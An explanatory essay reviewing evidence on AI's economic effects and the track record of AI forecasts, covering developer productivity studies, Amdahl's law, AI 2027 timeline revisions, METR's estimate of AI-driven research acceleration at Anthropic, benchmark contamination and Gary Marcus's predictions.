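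*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. For those using every generation of tools, including autonomous agents, lines of code rose to 17.3 times the earlier level. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

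The gains shrank further when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where better code might still bring gains.

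*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but completed work did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision.

### Amdahl's law

A simple rule explains much of the gap between code and releases. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The rule applies to any job with several parts:

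S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speedup, p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work: 36 for writing code and 64 for deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and dealing with users. AI then makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, in line with the 180% rise in commits. The coding now takes about 13 hours and the other work is unchanged, so the release takes 77 hours. The team can produce 1.3 releases in the time that one used to take, a 30% increase. No study measured the 36 hours, which was chosen to reproduce Demirer and colleagues' result. But the example shows that a large rise in coding and a modest rise in releases can both be real.

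If AI wrote the code instantly, the team would still need 64 hours per release, so output could rise by at most 56%. The gain could be smaller than the formula implies, because extra code makes other work harder. If the extra code added 10 hours of review per release, the increase in releases would fall from 30% to about 15%.

The 30% ceiling could rise. AI is moving into review as well, as He and colleagues found, and if it made 90% of the work 2.8 times as fast, output would rise about 2.4-fold. Forecasters who expect large effects can therefore accept Amdahl's law and argue that p will grow. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a related calculation from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good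 and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

### How new technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the same reasoning from a software team to the whole economy. They forecast "decades" because four stages, each with its own delays, lie between a better model and a more productive society.

The first is invention, the creation of new methods and more capable models. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists herding as a limit on invention, since researchers who crowd around one approach may neglect better ones. Companies must then turn models into products. A model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell for important work, and fixing the remaining errors can take longer than building the first demonstration.

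In the next stage, early adoption, people try the products and learn what they are good for. The developers He and colleagues studied took about nine months of using AI to double their output, even at a company that put no limit on what they could spend. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn from real driving, which their makers could expand only gradually.

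Reorganization is often the slowest stage. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, the earlier stages are developing a language model, building a legal research tool on it, and persuading law firms to use the tool. Even after the firms agree, they may have to change how they train junior lawyers, check work and charge clients. Factories had a similar problem with electricity. Many owners at first just replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, and the larger gains came when they rearranged the factory around many smaller motors.

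Some institutions don't modernize even when the downsides of keeping old technology are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century.

Economic history gives this account some support. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that steam power's gains in Britain came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. But it adds that information technology raised productivity much faster than early steam did. If each major technology spreads faster than the last, "decades" may be too long an estimate for AI.

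### Fast adoption, small measured gains

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (October 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor argued in September 2025 that ChatGPT's early growth proved little, partly because it had apparently taken another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. That slowdown was temporary, which weakens this part of their argument.

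Their stronger objection is that user counts don't show how long people use AI or what they use it for. In the slides, Narayanan cites figures suggesting that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He puts the resulting increase in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it. Those figures are from 2025 or earlier. If people used AI for a third of their working hours with the same 25% gain, productivity would rise by about 8%, a very large increase.

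Revenue is better evidence than user numbers that people find AI useful, because customers have to pay. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is useless at work.

But spending can grow much faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so the company's spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. The tool may still have been worth the money, since developers' time is expensive, but we can't tell from Anthropic's revenue how much more its customers produced.

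AI's effects could appear in employment data before they appear in productivity data. US job postings for software developers, for example, fell steeply after peaking in 2022.

If AI caused most of that fall, that would be strong evidence against the claim that social effects will come slowly. But the fall began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI probably didn't start it. Chen and Stratton found no effect on total employment at firms that adopted coding agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their data end in March 2026, though, and comparing firms would miss a fall in hiring that affected all of them equally.

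GDP figures need care too, because the AI boom involves a lot of construction, and building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Gains in productivity, or output per hour worked, look small so far. Narayanan's figures imply a gain of less than one percentage point, and Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in completed work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small gains at this stage, but such gains are not yet strong evidence against forecasts of rapid change. Firms have had capable agents for only a year or two, and the gains from reorganizing around them would barely have had time to appear in national statistics.

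## Have AI forecasts been too high or too low?

Most of the AI forecasts that can already be checked were about what AI systems can do, not about the economy. These capability forecasts have usually been too low. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, have done worse than AI experts.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the results AI reached:

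| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These errors were related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general was likely to get all four wrong. But the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 32 times too high.

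Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended current trends. This counts somewhat against the view that forecasters extrapolate too much, though the algorithm did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

Some of the largest errors were about mathematics. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for such a result was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though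 formal validation could take several years. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that, days before that proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Judging the Metaculus forecasters by that figure is a little unfair because, as Mowshowitz points out, many of them do not keep their predictions up to date. An older snapshot of the question, in the sidebar of casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), has a median of April 2044 and a range from June 2030 to February 2075, so even the start of the range was more than three years too late.

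### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

The 2022 tournament can't show whether anyone has overcorrected since. A better test is a survey of 421 people who predicted, around the start of 2025, where AI would be at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

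| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

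This group seemed the most likely to have overcorrected, but its forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, and it expected only about half the actual revenue. Its clearest overestimate was of public concern.

Other forecasters have changed their minds less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP panelists raised their estimates of AI's long-term impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. But under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, the median expert still expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panelists also predicted that METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, would reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed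 in May. The charge of overcorrection therefore applies, at most, to a much smaller group that expects AGI much sooner.

### AI 2027 and its 65% pace

Some forecasts were too high. Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 came true mainly in programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that general-purpose assistants, which were supposed to order dinner or book travel, struggled to find regular users. *AI 2027*, the scenario they wrote with others at the AI Futures Project, had made a more cautious forecast than Altman's, describing the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable".

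The scenario's numbers were more aggressive. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario and found an overall pace of about 65%. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. If the pace stays constant, the effect on a date is simple:

actual wait = predicted wait / pace

At 65% of the scenario's pace, a milestone it put 12 months away would take about 18.5 months (12 / 0.65), a delay of six and a half months. At 75%, it would take 16 months. The delay grows with distance, so at 65% a milestone 24 months away would be about 13 months late.

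In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved the period back to mid-2028 through mid-2030. A delay of that size is a serious error for a forecast about 2027, but a small one compared with expecting no superintelligence for decades.

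The 65% also combines results that varied a lot. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months late. The authors were grading their own work and had to choose how to combine the results. A simple average of the individual predictions would have been 75%, but they used 65% because they thought it was the better measure.

### How the authors changed their forecasts

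By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected AI to automate coding well after the scenario's date. They counted coding as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

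Much of that change came from data. METR's newer measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, while the authors had previously assumed five and a half. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A critic could fairly suspect that judgment of overcorrection, since he changed a key assumption by a factor of three in response to one model.

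The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

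Their main reason was a report from METR on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They calculated that AI's contribution had sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

### What METR's estimate rests on

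METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on more than eleven weeks of work at the company. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4.

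METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This gives roughly the 1.7 figure, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Those details matter a lot for a forecast about 2027, because a bottleneck could stop the acceleration from continuing.

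The blogger nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, but Anthropic's showed no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost from reasoning training a year later. That would also help explain why the acceleration looks smaller across the industry than at Anthropic.

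Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying rate had not changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But the internal models are a small and recent part of the data, and both explanations predict that Anthropic's line would steepen.

If nostalgebraist is right, the case for a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is much weaker. The 2027 forecast would still have some support. One of Lifland and colleagues' simpler methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate without speeding up further, and it still puts a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027. But that method also assumes that benchmark progress brings better research judgment, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents badly lacked.

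Several other people, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reacting to the same partly redacted report, and if METR is wrong, many of them will be too.

### Do AI companies exaggerate the most?

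Excitement about AI helps companies raise money, attract staff and sell products. If these incentives explained most forecasting errors, company leaders would have made the largest errors, and their forecasts would have been too high.

Todd's comparison gives this argument limited support. He found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as the leaders said, would have done well.

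The choice of questions probably makes optimists look more accurate than they are. Todd made most of the numerical forecasts he discusses, many of them as a member of the LEAP panel, and they are mainly about benchmark scores and revenue, both of which rose fast. He also had a reputation to defend, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports his own misses. He predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

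Anthropic's boldest prediction, made in 2025, was that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. That prediction is still unresolved, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. People without a commercial stake can also be too optimistic. The outside economists and machine learning experts who made predictions about METR's 2025 trial expected AI to save developers a lot of time, but it slowed them down.

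Incentives can also make a company play down its progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two.

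METR also read a private version of that report, in which Anthropic was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

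Anthropic described its progress more modestly than its own evidence suggested, even though it was about to sell shares to the public. Nobody has shown that it chose its wording to avoid the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Are the scores themselves inflated?

If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data and raise its score, a forecaster who correctly predicted the model's real ability will look too pessimistic. This could have happened with the three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, because their questions had been public for years.

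Leaked answers can't explain some other results. The Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, and superforecasters were even further off on the gold medal than on the benchmarks. Nobody could have leaked the answer to an unsolved problem, either. Besides the Riemann proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open mathematical problems in October 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027.

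Contamination can inflate benchmark scores but not revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. But revenue can overstate how useful AI is if customers overestimate how much it helps them, as the developers in METR's study did.

Contamination could only partly distort METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, because the estimate compares two rates of growth. If contamination had added the same number of points to every model's score, neither rate would change. Contamination could create a false acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025. That is possible, but critics would need evidence of such a change, not just evidence that contamination exists.

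Bad benchmarks can also make forecasts look too high. Both *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were to blame because it believed only 5% to 10% of them were flawed. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark, enough to limit a model to about 84% unless it had seen the answers in training. The survey's forecast of 88% was probably unreachable without such contamination.

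Most of the results that the objection does not apply to come from tasks whose answers a computer or an expert can check. These results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, but much weaker evidence about open-ended research or social change. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that 2027 will look much like 2025 has not failed yet.

### Marcus's record

Marcus warned in August 2023 that generative AI might turn out to be a "dud" whose revenue would never justify its valuations. He presented this as a possibility, so he was not wrong. But a product that earns more than $100 billion a year is not a commercial dud, even if the companies that sell it struggle to make a profit.

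Marcus's forecasts have been worst on mathematics. Häggström recalls that in September 2024, Marcus chastised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI solved it 26 months later. According to Todd, Marcus also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as "pure fantasy", though Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

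His claim in November 2026 that the AI bubble had popped looks premature. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they rose 17% on their first day of trading, November 19. They fell below the offer price within a week, which briefly seemed to support him. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Two weeks of volatile trading can't rule out a bubble, but it is hard to say that one has popped when investors are paying about $120 a share.

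His most testable prediction is a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, a year from now. One of them, turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks close to done. Three others are much harder to judge: Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three. The Riemann proof might have been a candidate for a Nobel-caliber discovery, but Alpöge guided the work.
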